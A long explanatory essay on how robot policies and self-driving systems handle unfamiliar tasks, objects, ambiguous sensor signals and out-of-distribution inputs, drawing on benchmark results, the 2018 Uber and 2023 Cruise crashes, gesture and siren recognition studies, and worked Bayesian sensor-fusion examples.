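Finding out which changes cause failures takes many trials. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo, to run many of them without a robot. They trained Veo further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would show next, given an image of the scene and a series of planned arm positions. The policy responds to the generated images, Veo generates the result, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot succeeded.

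The researchers checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tabletop tasks. To test unfamiliar conditions, they used an image editor to change one thing in a familiar scene, then rebuilt the edited scene with real props. Each change added a coloured cloth over the table, a small or large soft toy that the robot had to ignore, or a new object that it had to handle, such as a pink kitchen brush or a blue teacup.

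For the policy that did best on familiar scenes, performance suffered least with the soft toys, more with the cloth, and most with the new objects. The real trials supported this ranking. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions. The simulator underestimated how often the robot succeeded, so its rankings are more trustworthy than its percentages. All five policy versions in this part of the study had low success rates on new objects.

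The generated videos suggest why. When the instruction was to put the pink brush in the bowl, the arm headed for a banana, though it may have been able to grip the brush. Choromanski and colleagues found that in a significant share of the failures with new objects, the robot went to something more familiar. A shortcut from scene to action would produce this error, but so might a model's inability to tell which object was the brush.

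### What high benchmark scores hide

Many research groups compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The test scenes closely resemble the training demonstrations, and leading models now succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which introduces a modified version of the test, attributes scores above 90% on the original largely to "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set".

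In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies by changing seven aspects of a scene: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the amount of sensor noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%. The test has 10,030 tasks and 21 finer types of change, according to *See What Matters* (2026).

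Newer methods have recovered much of this loss. Most policies express movements in fixed coordinates, but the policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses them relative to what the robot currently observes. Its results on LIBERO-Plus show that some changes are still difficult.

| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 98.3% |
| Background | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 84.0% |
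| Object layout | 82.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 80.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 66.0% |

Changes in geometry do much more harm here than changes in appearance, which do little. This makes sense because a yellow lamp doesn't change the movement needed to reach a cup, but when the cup is seen from a different angle, the policy must work out again how the image relates to the arm. An unusual starting position can put the robot in a state the demonstrations never covered, as a mistake can in Ross and Bagnell's analysis.

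The 80.1% for wording is harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions made little difference to the models they tested, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. If a scene has only one task associated with it, a policy can ignore the instructions and still pass every test that rewords them. A better test is to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

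These tests all took place in simulation and mostly used research models trained on far less data than the largest commercial ones. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a more recent test, compares each policy with its own score on unaltered tasks, which at least makes a steep drop easier to notice.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a policy meant to work outside the laboratory. The company said the model could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen, but admitted that it was "far from perfect". Its successor, π0.7, followed in April 2026 and is the newest model the company has named.

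Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In 14 scenarios, a person gave it three to six instructions in a row, such as to put something away or clean up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of these instructions than π0.5 did. It also did much better than earlier models on indirect requests, such as to pick up an object that someone would use to eat soup. Overall, its success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

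Two of the tests required the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In the data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In one test, the robot had to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In the other, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. Earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did substantially better, but on the fridge task it needed a second model that generates a picture of how the scene should look after the next step.

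Success on these reversals is better evidence of understanding than success on any number of paraphrases, because a policy that ignores the words would fail the reversals. It suggests that the best VLAs no longer show the complete disregard for language that Fei and colleagues found, at least when the instruction is clear and the objects are familiar.

Another test used a pair of heavy industrial arms that nobody had recorded folding laundry. π0.7 folded shirts with them in 80% of attempts, and ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The policy gripped the cloth from directly above, which differed from its demonstrations but suited the larger arms.

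Physical Intelligence had less success with a task involving a sweet potato and an air fryer. Its post about the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot made a few false starts after a single instruction and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Engineers then used those spoken steps to train a higher-level policy, which could direct the robot without the person.

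The air fryer example also shows how hard it is to establish that a task is new. After a long search, the company found two recordings in its data of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with a collection this large, they cannot say definitively which tasks are unseen. Some of the 60–80% may therefore come from partly familiar tasks.

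*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco, where humanoids tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They completed the entire task in 56% of attempts, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on a vast collection of recorded human activity. This is striking evidence that broad pretraining helps with new rooms, though it comes from the company's own trials.

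Figure's 56% isn't comparable with the higher π0.7 results because Figure counted only complete tasks, while the π0.7 kitchen trials counted individual instructions. A robot that gets each of five steps right 89% of the time will complete all five in about 56% of attempts, if the steps are independent.

Success rates like these are too low for most paying customers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that gives outside developers access to the company's latest models. Developers upload recordings from their own robots and use them to train the models further. The company evidently expects that many new workplaces will still need their own data.

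### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. The company says on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, that the system can complete a variety of tasks it was not trained on. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, also says the system can generalise to new situations and goals, but gives no success rates for this.

The figures DeepMind did publish at the launch, reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), mostly measure dexterity. A humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. These figures don't measure how the model copes with novelty, but they show that a robot can understand a request and still fail because its hands aren't good enough.

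More relevant evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which documents a smaller model in the same family that runs on the robot itself. It lists difficulty generalising to tasks unlike those in the training data as a known limitation. It also reports how the model adapts to robots introduced late in its training. As the hours of data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one type of arm and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another robot. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The new model learns to control an unfamiliar robot much faster, but it performs poorly before it has that data.

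The best figures by type of novelty are for the predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new kinds of instruction, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the task called for new movements. As in the LIBERO-Plus results, changing the required movement lowered performance far more than changing the appearance, which had little effect.

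### A surgical robot and an improvised brush

Some of the strongest evidence for learned policies comes from surgery. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal and tested it on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. GDN Online reports that the researchers had removed the gallbladders and livers from pigs. According to DOTmed, the work involved 17 tasks, including identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting tissue.

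Each gallbladder had a somewhat different anatomy. The researchers also changed the robot's starting position and used blood-like dye to change the tissue's appearance, and the robot adjusted to both. Similar changes in geometry and appearance caused trouble in the LIBERO tests.

The robot corrects itself using two policies. A high-level policy gives instructions in words, and a low-level policy turns them into movements. If the low-level policy makes an error, the high-level policy can issue a correction before moving on to the next task. People can give similar corrections aloud, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". The published version of *SRT-H* reports that this two-level design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions.

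This directly addresses compounding errors, provided that the training data include recoveries. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same operation, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 operations on pig tissue, and deliberately includes some that show how to recover after something has gone wrong.

Eight successes out of eight is a small sample, because a robot with a true success rate of 69% would complete eight in a row about one time in twenty. The organs also lay outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Dye imitates the look of blood, but real bleeding may force a surgeon to stop the planned step and deal with it first.

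Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes how researchers taught a robot running GEN-1.5, a model from the American company Generalist, to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana flat and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either object for this task. A policy that only replayed the sweeping motion would not have tipped the dustpan, but a demonstration doesn't show how often this would work.

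### Which kinds of novelty are still difficult

The best policies now cope well with new lighting, backgrounds and clutter. They can also manage in new rooms when the task is familiar, though Figure's robots still failed to finish almost half the time. The largest models also seem able to follow clear instructions that use unusual words.

It is harder to say how well policies cope with new objects. The Gemini policies in the Veo study did badly with them in 2025, while the later π0.7 and GEN-1.5 handled some of them well. The difference may come from broader data, better methods or easier tests, and nobody has tested all of these models on the same objects. Policies remain unreliable with new movements, long tasks without demonstrations, and new robot bodies. The shirt-folding result is an exception for new bodies, but the air fryer and the On-Device 2 figures suggest that robots usually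 need coaching or more data first.

A household robot that succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks may be useful if its failures are harmless and someone is there to fix them. The same rate would be unacceptable for a self-driving car at a roadblock.

### New objects and new goals

In nearly all of these tests, a person states a goal that stays right throughout, and the robot has to find a new way to achieve it. Using a banana as a brush is inventive, but the robot still has to get the blocks into the bowl. In the traffic break on I-280, however, the right response was to stop trying to make progress for a few minutes. Steering past the patrol cars more skilfully would have made things worse.

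Success on new objects is therefore only limited evidence of how a robot will handle situations that no specification covers. It shows that a policy can recognise unfamiliar things, and a robot cannot respond properly to a person or hazard it has failed to recognise. The reversed π0.7 tasks also show that a good policy can depart from its learned behaviour when given a different goal. If a person or another model could work out the right goal, the policy might well carry it out, but these results do not show that the policy would detect by itself that the goal should change.

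Choromanski and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used the Veo simulator to search for scenes in which following an instruction literally would be unsafe. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop with a pair of scissors on it, it did so without moving the scissors. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way. They were looking for failures, so the examples don't show how common this behaviour is.

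These robots arguably didn't need a new goal. Somebody who asks for a closed laptop obviously wants a working one, so moving the scissors is part of the original request. This blurs the line between a new method and a new goal, but it doesn't make the robot's task easier, because the policy still has to infer a wish that the instruction leaves out.

Demonstrations could teach some of this. If demonstrators consistently pause when a hand gets in the way, a VLA can learn to pause for hands, though it may not pause for a cat. But most recordings show people completing the task they were given, so examples of people sensibly giving up are probably rare.

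A more informative test would keep the instruction the same and change the scene so that the person giving it would want something different. For example, researchers could ask a robot to close a laptop, first when scissors are lying beside it and then when they are on the keyboard. A policy that always closes the laptop would get half the scenes right, but it would score zero if researchers gave credit only for handling both scenes in a pair correctly.

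## How well can machines interpret ambiguous sensor signals?

To leave a laptop open because there are scissors on its keyboard, a robot must first recognize the scissors in its camera images. Images, distance readings and sounds often have more than one plausible interpretation. They can be ambiguous for different reasons, and a remedy for one kind of ambiguity may not help with another.

### Why signals are hard to read

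Some signals are weak. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes 100 metres away may take up only a few dozen pixels in a camera image and return a handful of points to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Better sensors help, and so does time, because the car gets closer and random noise averages out. If the errors in separate readings are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*.

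Other signals are strong but have two plausible interpretations. Suppose plastic sheeting hangs from scaffolding beside a road and bulges in roughly the shape of a person. There may be a worker behind it, or a stack of pipes. A sharper camera would show the bulge in more detail, but not what is causing it. The robot might be able to tell by using a heat-sensing camera, looking from the side, or waiting a few seconds to see whether the shape moves away.

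Sensors can also disagree. A radar may report an object in a lane where the camera detects nothing, because a metal plate in the road is reflecting the radar beam or because glare is hiding a stalled car. Taking more readings from the same two sensors often won't resolve the disagreement. Software can do better if it has trained on recordings in which someone established what was there, and has learned from them when each sensor tends to fail.

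A clear sensor signal can still have an ambiguous social meaning. A raised palm may be a greeting or an order to stop, and a robot can't tell which from a detailed image of the hand alone. It depends on who is raising the hand, whom they are looking at and what is happening around them. Waiting often helps, because people who get the wrong response tend to repeat the gesture more firmly.

As a rough guide:

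| Problem | More training data | Better sensors | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Helps somewhat | Help a lot | Helps if the noise varies or the object gets closer |
| Two plausible readings | Shows only how common each reading is | Help if they measure something different | Helps if the object or the viewpoint moves |
| Sensors that disagree | Helps if the records show which sensor was right | Help if they fail less often | Helps if the fault is brief |
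| Clear signal, unclear social meaning | Helps if the examples include the context | Help little | Often helps, because people react |

### Combining a camera and a lidar

Most robots carry several kinds of sensor and combine their readings, which engineers call sensor fusion. This usually improves accuracy, but it can produce more confidence than the readings justify.

Take the plastic sheet again. Suppose that before any readings, the software puts the chance of a person behind such a sheet at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The camera reading is 6 times as likely if a person is there as if nobody is, and the lidar reading is 4 times as likely. Write *H* for a person being there, *c* for the camera reading and *l* for the lidar reading. Bayes' rule gives

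odds(H | c, l) = odds(H) × [P(c | H) / P(c | not H)] × [P(l | c, H) / P(l | c, not H)].

The last ratio measures how much the lidar reading adds to the camera reading. If the two sensors make errors independently, the ratio is the lidar's usual 4. The odds are then 1/19 × 6 × 4 = 24/19, and the probability is about 56%. If the lidar repeats the camera's error and so adds nothing, the ratio is 1, the odds are 6/19 and the probability is 24%.

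Both sensors are quite likely to make the same error here because they mostly measure the surface of the sheet. If wind presses the sheet around a stack of pipes, both can detect the outline of a person.

Counting cases shows where the extra confidence comes from. Imagine 10,000 sheets, with people behind 500 of them.

| | Person behind the sheet | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| All sheets | 500 | 9,500 |
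| Camera indicates a person | 300 | 950 |
| Lidar indicates a person | 400 | 1,900 |
| Both do, with independent errors | 240 | 190 |
| Both do, if the lidar always follows the camera | 300 | 950 |

With independent errors, 240 of the 430 sheets that trigger both sensors hide a person, or 56%. If the lidar indicates a person wherever the camera does, 300 of 1,250 do, or 24%. Each sensor is equally accurate in both cases, so the overconfidence comes entirely from assuming independence. Engineers who tested the camera and the lidar separately would miss the problem. They would have to record both sensors at the same sheets and check how often both were wrong together.

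Real pairs of sensors usually fall somewhere in between. If the lidar adds a ratio of 2, the probability is about 39%.

A car should probably slow down at 24% as well as at 56%, so overestimating the risk may do little harm. The error is more dangerous when both sensors indicate that nobody is there. With the same ratios reversed, the independence assumption puts the chance of a person at 0.2%, when the correct figure for a lidar that adds no information is 0.9%, so the software would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

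Successive images from one camera share errors. If a robot treated three images of the same bulge as independent, each favouring a person by 6 to 1, it would wrongly raise the probability of a person to 92%.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go.

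| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
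| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software used an object's label to predict its goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to follow the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the label changed. Without the positions that showed Herzberg walking steadily across the road, it often treated her as stationary.

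The changing labels were understandable, since a person pushing a bicycle at night can resemble several things. Her movement was much less ambiguous. A program that ignored the labels and extended a line through her successive positions would probably have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

The car could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that rate gradually. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

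Uber's self-driving test car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, at about 39 mph, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator had been looking at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

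The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture, so ambiguous perception was only one factor. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If that's right, the car's sensors had supplied enough information in time.

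### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. After California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes.

The robotaxi's perception worked well at first. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car that hit her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her, that she fell and most of her body dropped out of the lidar's view, and that the left wheel ran over her before the robotaxi stopped.

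The software then classified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car's response to a side collision was to pull over, so it drove on with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it failed to detect this because of an error in its estimated location.

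A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. According to Fox Business, the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

The lidar's failure to detect her after the fall should have counted for very little. A sensor with no view of a spot gives the same empty reading whether or not somebody is there, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds that somebody is there should not change. Those odds should already have been high, because the car had been tracking a person directly ahead of it and had then hit something.

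In both crashes, the car chose its next action without using helpful evidence from moments earlier. The Uber software discarded Herzberg's past positions each time it reclassified her, and the Cruise car acted on its classification of the impact without accounting for a woman it had just been tracking. Better sensors might not have prevented either error. Both systems are now old, so the crashes do not show how current cars would behave.

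### Unclear images

Recent tests suggest that vision-language models still struggle to combine partial clues into a whole. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests this ability with 12 groups of tasks. People averaged 66% on a sample of 120 items. On a matched set of questions, two people scored 67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%. In one group of tasks, however, the top model score was 88%, compared with 71% for people.

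The gap between models and people is smaller for traffic scenes. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) compares the two on questions about short sequences of driving images. Four families of models averaged between 49% and 53%. People reached at most 56% when they looked at a collage of still frames and 65% when they saw the same kind of material in motion. The scores for people are peaks and those for models are averages, so the true difference may be smaller. Motion helped people considerably, which fits the idea that time can resolve some ambiguities, but they still missed more than a third of the questions.

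### Police gestures

Software can recognise a fixed set of hand signals quite accurately. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a system that identified gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to do so, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 8 metres. The paper also cites an independent review by the testing company TÜV Süd, which found that some commercial robotaxis can now respond to traffic police. However, researchers tested the gesture system under controlled conditions with a limited, standard set of gestures, and officers at an accident scene often improvise.

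Timing adds to the difficulty. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), which introduces a recogniser for Chinese traffic police signals, notes that software on the road can use only past frames. It should also avoid flickering between commands while the officer's arms pass through intermediate positions. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, describes a public collection of police gestures that avoids this problem by deliberately delaying its labels. In one video, the officer starts the "pull over" signal at frame 1,109 and completes the pose by frame 1,115, but the label begins only at frame 1,125. A model trained on such labels may score well and still react late.

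Vision-language models might cope better with improvised gestures because they are trained on such a wide range of pictures, but in one test three of them scored well below licensed drivers. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) reports the test, in which the models classified short clips, filmed for the study, of an actor directing an imaginary car. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many examples of a gesture a model finds with how often its guesses are right. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, while licensed drivers' descriptions of the same clips scored 0.70.

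The models often made crude mistakes. One version of Qwen answered "Stop" for 56 of 62 clips and "Hail" for the rest, so it was hardly distinguishing the gestures. But the test used only eight videos of one person against a white wall, and the drivers had an advantage because they had seen the whole videos and their titles. Bossen and colleagues also filmed real police officers directing traffic around a bicycle race, but they released those videos without labels, so they report no score for real officers.

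Naming a gesture is a different task from choosing how to respond to it. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight short descriptions of a setting, such as a building site with a moving crane or a lane with moving cars. Models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, take extra care, get help, do nothing special, or check because the meaning is unclear.

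OpenAI's GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A rule that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common answer for the setting would have scored 58.3%. When Kim and colleagues told the models in words which gesture the person was making, scores rose by at most 3.2 percentage points, so recognising the gesture was evidently not the main obstacle.

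A care home resident who is alone in a room and makes a telephone sign with thumb and little finger is probably asking for help. GPT-4o usually recognised the sign, but whenever it missed the request, its answer was that nothing special was needed.

Of the five models, three never chose to check in 4,800 questions and one did so 16 times, although checking was the right answer to 1,200 of them. GPT-4o chose it 1,276 times, which is close to the right total. The study has no human baseline. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the failure is worrying for any robot whose safety depends on asking when it is unsure.

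A shortage of examples may be one reason for the weak results. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) draws on a set of 346 short videos of pedestrians and cars, only 23 of which contain an explicit gesture to the vehicle. A vehicle must also retain a signal after recognizing it, as the Waymo recall over unretained police hand signals shows.

### Sirens and other traffic sounds

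Microphones can detect what a car's cameras can't see, such as an ambulance with its siren on behind a building. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) finds that sirens from out-of-sight vehicles and shouted warnings are largely absent from the data and software that researchers use for learned vehicle perception. Commercial cars are partly ahead of this research, since Waymo's 2017 safety report already described microphones for detecting sirens.

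The absence of a siren is poor evidence that no emergency vehicle is near. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) notes that crews sometimes drive without sirens, and that a car's microphones may also pick up a siren before the vehicle is in view of its cameras. A system that detects both light and sound can cover both cases.

Light and sound also make a good pair because they mostly fail for different reasons, unlike the camera and lidar at the plastic sheet. A building hides flashing lights but lets some sound around it, and a noisy lorry drowns out a siren without dimming the lights. Agreement between light and sound is therefore stronger evidence, although their errors are not fully independent, since heavy rain can degrade both.

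Detecting a siren is less useful without locating it. In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and Adeola (2026) mounted a row of microphones on a car and used lidar to label the true positions of moving vehicles around it. A model trained on the sounds and the car's own speed could estimate the direction and distance of nearby vehicles. The dataset is small, at just under 5,000 samples, and the model does not determine what a siren requires other drivers to do. None of this research on vehicle sound includes a human baseline.

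### Unfamiliar machines

The best public measurements of how well machines interpret weak and unfamiliar sounds come from factories. The DCASE challenge, an annual competition in sound recognition, asks teams to detect faulty machines from their sound after training only on recordings of healthy ones. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026) explain in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* that teams develop their methods on seven types of machine and then apply them to five new ones, such as sewing machines and toy drones. For each new machine, they get 990 clips of normal operation under one set of conditions and only 10 under another, in which the speed, load or background noise may differ.

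The software gives each clip an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The official result combines AUC with a version of it computed only at low false-alarm rates.

The best entry in 2026 scored 70.2, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 59.8 (DCASE, 2026). The winner's AUC ranged from 68% for toothbrushes to 89% for a blower, so it had learned something useful about machines that were absent from development. But it detected only 47% of the faulty drone clips, and about a quarter of its drone alarms were false. It caught every blower fault, but 39% of its blower alarms were false.

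Setting the threshold was a serious problem in itself. The entry in 32nd place raised an alarm for every clip from all five machines. It tended to score faulty clips higher than normal ones, but without examples of faults, the team had no good way to choose the score that should trigger an alarm.

In the previous year's competition, 20 of 35 teams beat both baselines, but a high score on the machines used for development did not indicate a high score on new machines (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*). Among the leading teams, those that did better in the well-recorded conditions tended to do worse in the others.

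The 2026 DCASE organisers added a second microphone farther from the machine. It picks up less of the machine and relatively more of the background, so comparing the two channels can help software separate a fault from factory noise. A second microphone is an inexpensive way to strengthen a weak signal. DCASE publishes no human scores, and it is unclear how well an experienced mechanic would do with a machine they had never heard.

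### When people disagree about the label

Nearly all these scores depend on a single correct answer for each example, but people sometimes disagree about what it is. In one of Bossen's clips, an actor pushes both palms back and forth toward the camera to signal "reverse", so that is the official answer. A licensed driver who watched the clip thought the gesture meant stop or slow down. Calling this a human error seems harsh, as plenty of drivers would read the gesture that way.

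Some researchers record how people disagree about an ambiguous picture instead of giving it a single label. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 people's answers for each of 10,000 small pictures from a standard image-recognition test. Nearly everyone agrees on most of the pictures, but for some the answers split between, say, cat and dog. Models trained on the full spread of answers did better on pictures from other collections than models trained on single labels.

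The effect on training is easy to work out. A common training method penalises a model by

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the correct answer assigned to label *k* and qₖ is the model's probability for it. Suppose 30 of 50 people read a gesture as "stop" and 20 as "reverse". If the dataset keeps only the majority answer, a model that gives "stop" 99% has a loss of 0.01, and a model that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Training pushes the model toward near-certainty. With the people's actual shares, the 99% model has a loss of 1.85 and the 60% model only 0.67, so training now rewards a model for matching the doubt.

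A split vote doesn't show why people disagree. The CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a sharper photograph would settle most arguments over cats and dogs, but it wouldn't settle what the palms meant. Some votes may also come from people who weren't paying attention, and a majority can be wrong about what an officer wants.

Human disagreement is also useful for testing models. *Robusto-2* (2026) compares models with people on questions about driving videos from Lima and New York, such as how cluttered a scene is or how likely a crash is in the next moments. It measures how closely people agree with one another and uses that range as the standard for the models. This standard allows for reasonable differences between a model and any one person. The models' agreement with people fell within the human range on factual questions but below it on ratings and reasoning.

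### Keep options open, look again or commit

Software can track several interpretations of an ambiguous signal at once, each with its own probability. Suppose a system in Uber's position had given an object a 40% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 30% of being a pedestrian, and that the chances of each moving into the car's lane were 5%, 20% and 90%. The overall chance of the object entering the lane would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 35%. Software that used only the most likely label, vehicle, would have estimated 5%. All three interpretations can share one record of the object's past positions, so the software need not discard that record when the most likely label changes.

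Keeping several interpretations open takes more computation. Ten objects with three possible labels each give 59,049 combinations, and engineers have to discard most of them. If they discard unlikely combinations too readily, the software will again commit to an interpretation too early.

A robot can sometimes learn more by moving than by analysing the same image for longer. A car that stops short of the plastic sheet and edges sideways may get a view that is nine times as likely under one reading as under the other. That view would raise the probability of a person from 24% to 74% or lower it to about 3%, and either result would make the next decision easier. Moving works well for hidden or oddly shaped objects and less well for gestures, though a small movement may prompt the officer to signal again. It can also be the most dangerous choice, for example when a person is under the car.

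Deciding early makes sense when delay is harmful. In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald analysed the rule of collecting evidence until the odds pass a set limit in either direction, then deciding. If the odds that a person is present start at 1 to 19 and each new independent image doubles them, nine images are enough to pass 19 to 1, which takes 0.3 seconds at 30 images a second. Real images share many of their errors, so the software should wait longer or accept a less certain answer.

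Keeping several interpretations open seems the best default, because it preserves the information that the other two approaches need. A car can also brake before it has settled on a label, as the car in the Tempe crash needed to do. The Cruise car had much less need to hurry because it had already stopped. Although a stationary car in a traffic lane can be hit from behind, a few more seconds would have allowed the Cruise car's software to check the impact against the side camera and its own record of the woman ahead.

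## Can a robot detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation?

A robot that has misread a scene can still avoid harm if it has some sign that its usual judgement is unreliable there, because it can then slow down, look again or call for help. Engineers have tried several such signs, and the easiest to obtain is the confidence that a network outputs with each answer.

### Why a network's own confidence misleads

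A network that sorts images into classes computes a raw score z_k for each class *k*, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The network's probabilities add up to 1 across the classes it has learned, so none is assigned to "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores for each class. Suppose a network distinguishes cars from lorries. An ordinary car scores 5 for "car" and 1 for "lorry", which gives "car" a probability of 98%. A horse-drawn carriage resembles neither and scores −3 for "car" and −7 for "lorry". The difference is still 4, so "car" still gets a probability of 98%.

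Unfamiliar inputs can even raise confidence. In the simplest classifiers, the difference between the scores grows steadily with distance from the boundary between the classes. An input twice as far out as the ordinary car gets a difference of 8 and a confidence of 99.97%, even if the training data contained nothing that far out. Deep networks are more complicated, but Sinha and colleagues report that they too are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. Even a network that is well calibrated on familiar images can lose that calibration when conditions change.

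Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) give a similar measure of confidence. They write each movement as a series of symbols, or tokens, and give each token a probability. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, tried four ways of turning these probabilities into a warning score. On a real robot arm, with tasks not used to tune the detectors, the scores had an AUC (the measure used in the DCASE competition) between 46% and 54%, about the same as guessing. One likely reason is that a model may spread its probability over several movements simply because all of them would work.

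### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the model's confidence and measures how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing pixels works badly, since the same kitchen at dusk differs in almost every pixel. Engineers usually compare features instead, the list of numbers *z* that a network computes from the input in one of its later layers. They work out the average μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

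d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

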